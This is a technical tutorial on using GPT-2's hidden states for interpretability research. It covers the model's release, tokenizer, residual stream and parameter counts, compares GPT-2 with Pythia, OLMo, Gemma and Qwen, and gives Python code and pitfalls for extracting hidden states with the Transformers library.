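# Using GPT-2's Hidden States for Interpretability Research

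## GPT-2 and the hidden states it computes

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. OpenAI trained it and released it in four sizes in 2019. Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs by examining the numbers inside them. In GPT-2, researchers usually examine the hidden states, which are vectors (lists of numbers), one for each piece of the text at each depth of the network. Many studies start with GPT-2 largely because anyone can download it and print its hidden states on a laptop.

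### Release, sizes and training text

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI said it was withholding the model because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It gave outside researchers a much smaller version to experiment with, followed by a medium model in May and a large one in August. On 5 November 2019, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far", OpenAI released the largest model, with code and weights. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) appeared the same day.

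| Version | Name in the Transformers library | Blocks | Numbers per hidden state | Parameters, as first published | Parameters, corrected | Released in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | gpt2 | 12 | 768 | 117M | 124M | February |
| Medium | gpt2-medium | 24 | 1,024 | 345M | 355M | May |
| Large | gpt2-large | 36 | 1,280 | 762M | 774M | August |
| XL | gpt2-xl | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542M | 1,558M | November |

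In the original paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues used the name GPT-2 only for the largest model. Later writers mostly use it for the whole family. Much interpretability work studies GPT-2 small, the 12-block version, and the walk-through below uses that version.

All four sizes were trained on the same text, a collection named WebText. Radford and colleagues wanted varied writing but found too much unintelligible material in ordinary web crawls. So they relied on the users of Reddit, a link-sharing site, to filter pages, and collected every outbound link that had earned at least three points from other users. That gave 45 million links, none from after December 2017. After they extracted the text and removed duplicates, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 GB.

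OpenAI also removed every Wikipedia page from WebText, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have complicated its evaluations. Some overlap remained. One reading test it used included *The Jungle Book*, which was also in WebText. Researchers can't easily check a new test set for overlap, because OpenAI never published the full collection. It released a subset in May 2019, and other people built a public imitation, OpenWebText, using the same method.

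### From text to scores

Before GPT-2 processes a text such as "Hello world", a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Radford and colleagues built this vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges adjacent units that often occur together. As a result, common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are split into several. Because every string consists of bytes, the tokenizer can encode any string.

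Without restrictions, the tokenization procedure wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so GPT-2's developers forbade merges between different kinds of character. They made an exception for spaces, so a token in the middle of a sentence usually includes the space before it. Hugging Face, the company that maintains the Transformers library, gives an example on its documentation page for the model, *GPT-2*. "Hello world" becomes tokens 15496 and 995, but with a space in front, the first number changes to 18435. The same word at the start of a text and later in it can therefore be two different tokens, each with its own vector.

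The model first looks up each token's row in the token embedding matrix, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. It then adds a row from a second matrix, which has one row for each of the 1,024 positions in the longest text the model can take. The sum is the token's starting hidden state. For "Hello", the first token, this is token row 15496 plus position row 0, and for " world", it is token row 995 plus position row 1. At this point, neither hidden state contains information about the other word.

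Twelve blocks then change these vectors, always by addition. The code for this is short enough to check directly in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, and it comes to one update, repeated for k = 0 to 11:

**h(k+1) = h(k) + attention(LN(h(k))) + MLP(LN(m(k)))**

Here h(k) stands for the hidden states of all tokens after k blocks, so h(0) is the sum of the two embeddings. The running total halfway through the next block is m(k) = h(k) + attention(LN(h(k))). Each block has its own learned weights for each operation.

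**LN** is layer normalisation, or LayerNorm. For each token separately, it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation (with a tiny constant added to the variance to avoid division by zero). It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. GPT-2 applies this only to the copy of the vector that enters the attention or MLP step. The h(k) at the front of the formula is carried to the next block without being normalised, so it can grow large.

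**Attention** is the only operation that carries information from one token to another. A matrix of 768 × 2,304 weights turns each normalised vector into a query, a key and a value of 768 numbers each. The model divides these among 12 attention heads, 64 numbers to a head, and the heads work in parallel. Within a head:

1. The score between a receiving token and a source token is the dot product of the receiver's query and the source's key, divided by 8, the square root of 64.
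2. The code overwrites the score of every source that comes later in the text than the receiver with −10,000.
3. A softmax function turns the receiver's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A source with a score of −10,000 gets practically nothing.
4. The head outputs the average of the source values under those weights.

A matrix of 768 × 768 weights then combines the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector per token, and the block adds that vector to the token's hidden state. In the example, "Hello" can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 in every head. For " world", each head splits its weight between the two tokens, which is how the hidden state of " world" gets information about "Hello".

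The **MLP** is the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) gives it as MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out, where the b terms are learned offsets. The matrix W_in expands 768 numbers to 3,072. The GELU function, σ, then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones to about zero, and W_out brings the 3,072 numbers back to 768. In papers on GPT-2, "neuron" generally means one of these 3,072 intermediate values.

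After the twelfth block, the final LayerNorm rescales h(12). The library returns this rescaled vector, not h(12), as the last entry in its list of states, which matters when extracting them. The unembedding then takes the dot product of the rescaled vector with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, giving 50,257 scores, or logits, per position. A softmax turns these into probabilities. The scores at "Hello" predict the second token, and those at " world" predict the third. In training, OpenAI adjusted all the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token at every position.

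GPT-2 reuses its token embedding matrix as its unembedding matrix, so the vector that represents " world" in the input is also the vector that the final state has to point towards for " world" to score well as the next token. If the 12 blocks added nothing, a token's final state would be little more than its own rescaled embedding, and the highest scores would tend to go to the token itself and to tokens with similar embeddings. The blocks therefore have to turn a vector that identifies the current token into one that favours the next token. This is one reason to expect hidden states at different depths to represent different things.

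### The residual stream

Each block only adds to the hidden state, so h(12) is the sum of 25 vectors: h(0), 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream and proposed thinking of it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another, so a later layer can use what a much earlier one added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless another layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads do this.

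Their experiments used toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they left LayerNorm out of their algebra. Their description of the stream doesn't depend on those simplifications, since GPT-2's code performs the same additions. Two of their points affect how to treat a hidden state.

There are two reasons to look for directions in GPT-2 small's hidden-state space (weighted combinations of all 768 numbers) before asking what a single coordinate means. First, the model's 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons and 144 attention heads all communicate through the same 768 numbers, so it would be surprising if each number had its own function. Second, the architecture gives no special role to individual coordinates. If you rotate the whole space and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, the model's behaviour stays the same. Training can still make particular coordinates stand out, though,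 and it did in GPT-2.

### Each state depends only on the text so far

Because of the −10,000 in the attention step, a token's hidden state at every depth depends only on that token and the tokens before it. The state of "Hello" is the same whether the text continues with " world" or with anything else, apart from rounding in the arithmetic. In "The bank of the river", the state of " bank" can't reflect the river, because " river" comes later. To see how GPT-2 represents the meaning of "bank" in that phrase, a researcher has to look at the state of " river" or a later token, or rewrite the phrase so that " river" comes before " bank".

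The restriction comes from the training task. If the state of "Hello" could include information from " world", predicting " world" from it would be trivial. The restriction also gives each hidden state two uses. The state is used to predict the next token, and attention heads at every later position can read from it. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the stream is often dedicated to information about tokens other than the current one. A property found in a token's state may therefore have nothing to do with predicting the next token.

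### Why papers disagree about the size of GPT-2 small

Papers list GPT-2 small as having 117 million, 124 million or about 85 million parameters, but all three figures refer to the same model. The shapes of its matrices determine the count.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
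| Final LayerNorm | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Unembedding | same matrix as the token embeddings | 0 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

Within a block, the attention step has 2,362,368 parameters (the 768 × 2,304 and 768 × 768 matrices and their offsets). The MLP step has 4,722,432, about twice as many, and the two LayerNorms have 3,072. In a model of width d, each block has 12d² + 13d parameters. Applying this formula to the other three models' widths and depths, then adding the embeddings and the final LayerNorm, gives totals of 355, 774 and 1,558 million, which match OpenAI's corrected figures.

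The figure of 117 million, from the original paper, is an error that persisted. OpenAI later noted in the code repository that its first counts "were wrong due to an error", without saying what the error was. The figure of 85 million is correct but leaves out the embeddings, on the grounds that they are lookup tables and the blocks do the computing. The demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability work, describes GPT-2 small as an 80M-parameter model, which is presumably this count rounded. Counting the shared matrix twice, once as embedding and once as unembedding, gives 163 million.

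Whether a parameter count includes token embeddings matters most for the smallest model. They make up 31% of GPT-2 small's parameters but only 5% of GPT-2 XL's, so including them noticeably changes a comparison of the two models' sizes. Papers don't always state which count they use.

### What a hidden state might reveal

At any depth, the remaining blocks receive only the hidden states of the tokens so far, so any fact about the text that GPT-2's prediction depends on must be in those vectors in some form. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the model card for the smallest version, recommends the model's internal representation as a source of "features" for other tasks, meaning useful inputs to another program. Interpretability researchers instead use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the model represents, and Gurnee and colleagues describe features as directions in the space of internal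 vectors. Typical examples in Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* are "this text is Python code" and "this text is a Bible verse".

Studies of hidden states rest on the inference that if a simple procedure can read a property off the vector, the model has computed something related to that property. For example, the subject "The keys to the old cabinet" takes a plural verb, although its last token, " cabinet", is singular. If a researcher can tell from the last token's hidden state, across many sentences of this kind, whether the subject is singular or plural, that information can't have come from the token's embedding. Attention must have brought it over from " keys" or from something else earlier in the sentence.

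The inference has gaps, including one in the example. Attention may have carried over only the presence of an earlier word ending in "s", which often accompanies a plural subject but isn't the same thing. A flexible enough reading procedure could also compute the answer itself from information that GPT-2 never combined. Even a property that is in the vector may have no effect on what the model predicts. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point about single neurons, counting causal conclusions among the hardest to draw. Distinguishing these possibilities takes control experiments and direct changes to the hidden states, both of which come later in a study than the first successful reading.

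## Deciding whether GPT-2 is the right model to study

Researchers who study hidden states need to be able to read the vectors and change them. With most of the strongest language models, only the companies that built them can do this. GPT-2 is among the weakest of the models open to everyone else, yet researchers still used it in papers published in 2026. It became popular because it had open weights, took little compute to run, came with good tools and accumulated a large body of findings. Newer models now also have open weights and good tools, and some are just as small, so the best remaining reason to choose GPT-2 is usually the existing research on it.

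Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers use GPT-2. The closest count covers only research on grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025. BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a sentence in both directions at once, accounted for 30% of the results. BERT, GPT-2 and two BERT variants, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT, together accounted for 62%. GPT-2 was therefore one of the four most studied models in that field, though BERT was the most used.

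### Open weights

Commercial model APIs return text and sometimes a few token probabilities. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out that they don't return the values computed inside the model, including hidden states, or gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small internal changes. Outsiders can still compare such a model's answers with those of other models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) does this for 46 models, four of them closed, but its table of models has no parameter counts for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Outsiders can't train a probe on either of them without OpenAI's help.

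GPT-2's licence imposes few conditions. Hugging Face lists the small model under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the work, and lists *GPT-2 Medium* under a "Modified MIT License". In the modified version, OpenAI claims no ownership of the text GPT-2 generates and asks users to say that the model produced it. Researchers can therefore publish altered copies of the model along with their results. According to TransformerLens, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models are "gated", so downloading them requires an access token tied to an account.

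### What it costs to run

GPT-2 small takes up about 0.5 GB at 32-bit precision (four bytes per parameter). Hugging Face's *gpt2* gives matching file sizes of 496 MB at full precision, 248 MB at 16 bits and 125 MB at 8 bits. Running the model takes somewhat more memory than storing it. *Model Selection Guide*, ttsugriy's personal guide for newcomers, says GPT-2 small needs about 1 GB and GPT-2 XL about 7 GB, and notes that the small model runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

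The hidden states can easily take up more space than the model. Riemenschneider (2024), a class exercise at Heidelberg University, uses *GPT-2 small* and the first 1,000 sentences (25,533 words) of an annotated English web corpus. Storing one vector per word at one depth takes 78 MB. Storing all 13 entries that the Transformers library returns takes 1 GB, twice the size of the weights. A laptop can handle that, but a study of a million words would need 40 GB for all 13 entries and should probably keep only the depths it uses.

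Larger models need hardware that many students don't have. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, ran models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. A 27-billion-parameter model takes about 55 GB at 16-bit precision before it processes any text. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a 530-billion-parameter model needs 1 TB of memory, spread over several machines.

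Studying a small model can still take a lot of computing power. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used data-centre H100 cards for its experiments, most of which were on GPT-2 small. It repeated them with 30 random seeds and allowed up to 30 minutes for each instance. Repeating experiments this many times is a good use of a small model because it shows how much of a result is due to chance.

### Tools

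Four tools cover most of the work on GPT-2's hidden states.

- Transformers loads the model and returns the hidden states on request. This is enough for training a probe.
- TransformerLens gives every internal value a name, so that a researcher can save it, edit it or replace it while the model runs.
- nnsight does a similar job by letting the researcher write changes in PyTorch, the programming framework that most of these models use. With one extra setting, it sends the experiment to a shared remote service that already holds a much larger model.
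- Neuronpedia is a website for browsing the directions that sparse autoencoders have learned, including those for GPT-2 small.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) credits TransformerLens with reducing the need for large computers. The library saves programming time, but most of the reduction in computing needs comes from GPT-2's small size.

For several years, TransformerLens was a reason to choose GPT-2. Its developers rewrote each supported architecture in their own shared code, so new models were added late and small differences from the original code could cause errors. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. In April 2026, the library switched to wrapping Hugging Face's own code for each model, as Larson (2026) describes in *TransformerLens 3.0*. The new version launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, including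 Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Tool support is therefore no longer much of a reason to prefer GPT-2, except for beginners. The first example in TransformerLens's introduction loads GPT-2 on a CPU, and the course it recommends has learners code GPT-2 from scratch.

### Earlier findings as a yardstick

Researchers who invent a new way to find the parts of a model that matter for a task need to check it on a task where those parts are already known. For most models nobody knows which parts matter, but researchers have worked this out for several tasks in GPT-2 small. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares methods on four tasks whose circuits other researchers had already described, and three of those circuits are in GPT-2 small. One completes sentences with the right person's name (the indirect-object circuit), another picks a later year than the one in the sentence, and the third predicts a letter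 of an acronym.

Later researchers can also build on findings of this kind instead of starting over. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, cites an existing circuit, published sparse autoencoders, Neuronpedia and TransformerLens. Reusing earlier work can take more effort than expected, however. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) set out to reproduce a result from GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B about how models resolve conflicts between a fact they learned and a contrary statement in the prompt. The original code was public but spread across several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run.

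A published circuit is also only someone's best account of the model, so if a new method gives a different result, either could be wrong. Models with a circuit built in during training avoid this problem, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also uses a set of these, called InterpBench. But they are artificial, so researchers should test a method on both kinds of model.

Researchers disagree about whether so much attention to a few small models is good for the field. In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) call for studying individual models in depth. They complain that interest in a model drops once a stronger one passes it on a leaderboard, and compare deep study of one model to Brenda Milner's fifty years of work with the amnesiac patient H.M., which revealed the role of the hippocampus in memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues see a growing gap between the models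 researchers study and the more capable ones available. They looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied only models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. Better open models already existed, so they suspect that engineering difficulties kept researchers from using them.

The argument from H.M. only partly supports studying GPT-2. Biecek and colleagues accept that single cases produce hypotheses and that group studies must test how general these are. They also worry mainly about models that millions of people use, and GPT-2 isn't one of them. Perhaps a better excuse for staying with GPT-2 in 2022 was that the methods hadn't been scaled up. But by mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount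 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### What OpenAI kept back, and what fills the gap

OpenAI released none of GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Outsiders have only the 2019 subset of WebText and a list of its 1,000 most common web domains, which the model card on Microsoft Azure mentions. It is also uncertain how long OpenAI trained the models. Researchers therefore can't determine whether a particular sentence was in GPT-2's training data, when in training the model began to represent plural subjects, or whether another random seed would have produced the same hidden states.

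OpenWebText, the public imitation, can show roughly what GPT-2 read, but not whether a given page was in the original.

The best substitute for studies that need training checkpoints or multiple seeds is a set of models from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. In 2021 the center trained five models with GPT-2 small's architecture and five with GPT-2 medium's on OpenWebText, each from a different seed, and saved over 600 checkpoints per run. Researchers can use them to follow a property through training or to see whether it appears in all five models of a given size. Because these models were newly trained, they don't provide the original GPT-2's hidden states.

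Training another copy of GPT-2 has become cheap. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model of GPT-2 small's size and design in about 90 minutes for about $20 of rented computing. A model of GPT-2 XL's size took him 24 hours and $672. In early 2026 he matched GPT-2 XL's score on a set of benchmarks for about $73, but he changed the design, so that model is less useful to someone who wants a second GPT-2. He trained all three models on newer web text instead of WebText.

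A copy of GPT-2 can predict text as well as the original and still differ from it in other ways. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas trained a series of models with GPT-2 small's layout on 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. He then measured the loss (how badly a model predicts each next token) on FineWeb text he had held back. His best model had a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.50 for OpenAI's. Next he trained each model further on examples of instructions and answers, and had GPT-5.5 grade the results out of 100. OpenAI's model scored 26.7, his lowest-loss model scored 19.3, and none of his others scored above 20.7.

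Thomas hasn't found the cause. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, seems unlikely because a run with it scored only 12.9. He suspects that OpenAI trained for much longer, and the quality of WebText may have helped too. His models also keep separate embedding and unembedding matrices, which removes a constraint that shapes GPT-2's hidden states. He didn't examine hidden states himself, but his results are a good reason not to treat a copy with similar loss as interchangeable with the original, and to repeat the basic measurements when switching between them.

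### GPT-2 compared with Pythia, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen

Two of the main alternatives, Pythia from the non-profit group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, were made for research. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are stronger general-purpose models with open weights. TransformerLens and nnsight work with all five families, so the last column lists only what else is available for each.

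| Family | Sizes | Checkpoints during training | Training text | Other interpretability resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M to 1.6B | None from OpenAI; over 600 per run from Stanford's copies | Unpublished; OpenWebText imitates it | Known circuits, sparse autoencoders, many tutorials |
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 154 per model | Published | Sparse autoencoders for some sizes; extra seeds for the smaller models |
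| OLMo | OLMo 2: 1B to 32B; OLMo 3: 7B and 32B | Many per model | Published | OLMoTrace, which matches outputs to passages in the training text |
| Gemma | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B; Gemma 4: 12B, 26B and 31B, among others | None | Unpublished | Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and 3 |
| Qwen | Qwen3: 0.6B to 235B | None | Unpublished | Transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, for several Qwen3 sizes |

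GPT-2 and Pythia have changed little, while the other three families change so often that published studies lag behind them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* followed the sensible rule of taking the latest release of each family and the largest model in it that fits on one A100 card. When it appeared in August 2026, it covered OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, although OLMo 3 had been out since the previous November and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* had tested Gemma 4 in June. Anyone starting a study should look up the current release and check whether the resources they need exist for it, since an older version with sparse autoencoders may be more useful than a newer one without them.

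### A procedure, and three examples

A few checks, made in this order, settle most cases:

1. Give the model the task and see whether it can do it. If it can't, its hidden states won't show how the task is done.
2. Decide whether the question is about training, such as what text the model saw or when a property appeared. If it is, use Pythia, OLMo or Stanford's copies of GPT-2.
3. Look for an earlier result that could show your own to be wrong. GPT-2 small is often the model that has one.
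4. If several models are still possible, start with the smallest. Repeat the main result in another family before claiming that it holds for language models in general.

Suppose the study tests a new method for finding which attention heads matter. GPT-2 small is the obvious place to begin because it can do the indirect-object task, there are published circuits to compare with, and the question isn't about training. The setup in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* is worth copying. It uses one set of prompts to find a circuit, a separate 100 for validation and another 100 for the held-out test, so that no method gets credit for fitting the prompts it was built on. It also avoids comparing circuit sizes across all its tasks, because some circuits are lists of heads and others are lists of connections between components. Good results on GPT-2 small would justify trying the method on Gemma or Qwen,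 but they wouldn't show that it works there.

Whether GPT-2 suits a study of grammar depends on the grammatical property. For the number of the subject, the first check is whether GPT-2 gives " are" a higher probability than " is" after many phrases like "The keys to the old cabinet". Graichen and colleagues collected results from a benchmark built on pairs like this. The models' median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for several properties that involve meaning as well as form, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. GPT-2 small is therefore a reasonable choice for studying agreement in English and a riskier one for pronouns.

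The work also takes little compute. Riemenschneider's exercise needs only logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. There is room for new results too, since Graichen and colleagues found hardly any probing studies of models that read left to right. They think this is a historical accident, because probing had gone out of fashion by the time most work on such models began.

GPT-2 is the wrong choice for some versions of the question. Finding out when a model learns agreement requires checkpoints from its training. Comparing languages requires a model trained on more than English; Graichen and colleagues cite a study of subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish that used Gemma 2B. If the aim is to find the best grammatical representation, BERT-like models have an advantage, since left-to-right models trained on the same amount of data scored about nine points lower on the benchmark.

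Refusal of harmful requests fails the first check because GPT-2 has no trained tendency to refuse that a researcher could explain from its hidden states. OpenAI trained it only to continue text, and a harmful request is more text to continue. It may sometimes produce a sentence that looks like a refusal, because such sentences occur on the web. One could train GPT-2 to refuse, but it still scored only 26.7 out of 100 after Thomas's instruction training, and the study would mostly be about the researcher's own training data.

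Gemma or Qwen would be a better choice, ideally in a size available as both a base model and an instruction-tuned one, which is trained further to answer requests. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses such pairs from Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, although for a different question. A researcher can run the same harmful request through both models and look for what the extra training changed. GPT-2 small would still be useful for debugging the code before moving it to a larger machine.

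## Extracting the hidden states correctly

The Transformers library returns GPT-2's hidden states if you set one option. The arrays have the right shape even when you make one of the errors below, and most of these errors produce no warning. The most common is probably treating the last entry in the list as the same kind of vector as the other twelve.

### The list of 13 arrays

"The keys to the cabinet" is five tokens long. This code runs GPT-2 small on it and keeps the states:

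```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, GPT2Model

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("openai-community/gpt2")
model = GPT2Model.from_pretrained("openai-community/gpt2").eval()

inputs = tok("The keys to the cabinet", return_tensors="pt")
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)

states = out.hidden_states
print(len(states), states[0].shape)   # 13, (1, 5, 768)
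```

The shape means one sentence, five tokens and 768 numbers per token. Python counts from 0, so `states[8][0, 4]` is the vector for " cabinet" after eight blocks. In the notation used earlier, where h(k) is the running sum after k blocks, the list contains:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| State 0 | h(0), the token embedding plus the position embedding |
| States 1 to 11 | h(1) to h(11), the outputs of blocks 1 to 11 |
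| State 12 | h(12) after the final LayerNorm |

In a paper, a result "at layer 8" could refer to state 8 or state 9. The library's code also numbers blocks from 0, so block 12 is `model.h[11]`, and state 8 is both the output of block 8 and the input to `model.h[8]`, which outputs state 9. One experiment in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* replaces the residual stream at the start of each layer in turn. A note there explains that, because the replacement happens at the start of the layer, the heads responsible for the effect are in layers 7 and 8, not 8 and 9.

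When GPT-2 generates text through `generate()`, the first index of `hidden_states` selects the generation step and the second selects the depth. Step 0 covers the whole prompt, and each later step normally covers one new token. So `hidden_states[0][-1]` is the last state for every prompt token, whereas in the code above the same expression gives state 0 for every token of the last sentence in the batch.

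### The last entry has been through the final LayerNorm

For GPT-2, state 12 is the output of block 12 after the final LayerNorm. Hugging Face documents the list as the embedding output plus the output of each layer, which suggests that the LayerNorm hasn't been applied. Users have been unsure about this for years. One, running version 3.1.0, asked in *Last layer hidden state* on the Hugging Face forum whether the library takes the last entry before or after the final LayerNorm.

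The source code answers the question. The documentation of TextFlint, a toolkit for testing language software, includes a copy of the library's GPT-2 code from the version 4 era. Without the parts that don't matter here, its main loop is:

```python
stored = []
for block in blocks:
    stored.append(h)       # store first, then run the block
    h = block(h)
h = final_layernorm(h)     # normalise first, then store
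stored.append(h)
```

The loop stores twelve vectors, h(0) to h(11), each just before a block runs. After the twelfth block, the code normalises h(12) before storing it, so the list doesn't contain the raw output of block 12. The last entry in the larger models (state 24, 36 or 48) is also normalised.

The final LayerNorm rescales the vectors in state 12, so a graph of their length, distance or cosine similarity across depth can jump there for reasons unrelated to block 12. A linear probe is less affected because its weights can largely compensate for the LayerNorm's gains, offsets and mean subtraction, though not for the division by each token's standard deviation.

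### Version 5 of the library

Version 5 collects the hidden states differently, so the old loop isn't enough to establish what the new version returns. GPT-2's `forward()` now takes `output_hidden_states` as an extra keyword rather than as a named argument, so a misspelt option may go unnoticed until you find that `out.hidden_states` is `None`.

Hugging Face's guide to tracing model outputs describes the new mechanism. The library records the output of every block using forward hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls when a chosen part of the model finishes running. For language models, the collector then replaces the last recorded output, the raw h(12), with the model's final state, which has been through the LayerNorm. The raw h(12) is therefore still missing from the list.

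The library developer zucchini-nlp (2025) made this replacement optional because most vision models return the state before their last LayerNorm. It remained in place for language models, and seems unlikely to change soon because zucchini-nlp thought the language-model convention was probably "the ultimate correct version". These descriptions cover language models in general, so the next piece of code checks GPT-2 directly.

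The library release also matters when extracting states in several threads at once. In *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, Cyrilvallez (2026) reported that the library's earlier collector temporarily replaced parts of the model while it ran, so two threads using the same model could interfere with each other. In a test with a Llama model, the collected outputs were "fully random". The developers fixed this in February 2026 by using hooks, except when the user also compiles the model with `torch.compile`. They didn't backport the fix to version 4.

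### Recovering the output of block 12

The final LayerNorm receives exactly the vector that the list omits. A hook that runs just before it can save a copy:

```python
saved = {}
def keep_input(module, args):
    saved["h12"] = args[0].detach().clone()

handle = model.ln_f.register_forward_pre_hook(keep_input)
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
handle.remove()

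with torch.no_grad():
    normed = model.ln_f(saved["h12"])
print(torch.allclose(normed, out.hidden_states[12]))         # True
print(torch.allclose(saved["h12"], out.hidden_states[12]))   # False

comparable = list(out.hidden_states[:12]) + [saved["h12"]]
```

If the two lines print True and False, the installed version behaves as described, and `comparable` contains 13 residual stream vectors per token. If they print anything else, the installed version behaves differently. In `GPT2LMHeadModel`, the class that also computes next-token scores, the final LayerNorm is at `model.transformer.ln_f`.

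Comparing `out.hidden_states[-1]` with `out.last_hidden_state` is a weaker test. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that the two don't match in every model. In GPT-2 they match, but only because both come after the final LayerNorm.

Without the call to `handle.remove()`, the hook stays on the model. A leftover hook that only copies values wastes memory, but one that changes values will corrupt every later extraction. TransformerLens removes its temporary hooks automatically, but they can stay attached if an error stops the function first, and its demonstration recommends calling `model.reset_hooks()` when strange results appear.

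### Normalising state 12 twice

The logit lens, which estimates next-token scores from intermediate states, applies the final LayerNorm and then the unembedding. Both steps are correct for states 0 to 11 and for the recovered h(12). State 12 has already been normalised, so it needs only the unembedding.

It's easy to get this wrong when looping over the whole list. The forum post *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1] always returns the same logit regardless of the question* has code for a Llama model that normalises every returned state, including the last, before computing scores.

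The second normalisation would do no harm if LayerNorm only standardised its input. But it also multiplies by the gains g and adds the offsets b. If z is the standardised version of h(12), then:

- state 12 = g × z + b
- after a second pass: g × standardise(g × z + b) + b

The second pass applies the gains again, this time to values that already include the offsets. For example, with gains (1, 1, 2) and no offsets, the first pass turns the vector (1, 2, 3) into about (−1.22, 0, 2.45), and the second turns that into about (−1.07, −0.27, 2.67). The second result points in a different direction from the first, so the tokens' scores change relative to one another and the top prediction may change.

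Multiplying state 12 by the transposed embedding matrix, `model.wte.weight.T`, should reproduce the scores from `GPT2LMHeadModel` up to rounding. Any lens code should pass this test before a researcher looks at its results for earlier states.

### Spaces and words split into pieces

A leading space changes a word's token, which can cause problems in studies that take words from a list. If the model is run on "cabinet" alone and the result is compared with " cabinet" in a sentence, the two inputs are different vocabulary entries and possibly different numbers of tokens. The tokenizer's `add_prefix_space=True` option puts a space in front of the text, although Hugging Face cautions that this may reduce performance because GPT-2 wasn't trained that way. A space left at the end of a prompt is also a problem because it usually becomes its own token, so the "last token" is a space instead of the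 end of the last word.

Annotated corpora usually come already split into words. With `is_split_into_words=True`, the tokenizer puts a space before every word, including the first. Corpora often count punctuation marks as words, so the model gets "cabinet ." where normal text has "cabinet." It's safer to tokenize the original text with `return_offsets_mapping=True`, which gives each token's character range. The researcher can then match tokens to annotated words by position.

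If the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, the researcher has to choose a vector to represent the word:

- The first piece is a poor choice for most purposes. GPT-2 computes its state before it has processed the rest of the word. The same choice is reasonable with BERT, which reads in both directions.
- The last piece is the best default because it can attend to the whole word. It has a drawback for grammar studies, since the last piece may be an ending such as "ing" or "s". A probe could then identify the part of speech from the ending alone, without any help from the context.
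- The mean of all the pieces depends less on the ending, but it includes states that GPT-2 computed with only part of the word available.

Repeating the analysis on single-token words is an easy check, because all three choices then give the same vector. If the result holds only for split words, the choice of piece may have produced it.

### The start token

By default, Transformers adds no start token to GPT-2's input, so the first word of the text occupies position 0. The hidden state at that position is unusual enough to distort averages, as the next section explains. To keep real words out of it, a researcher can put the tokenizer's start token, number 50256, at the front of the text and then exclude that token's state. The same token also marks the end of a text.

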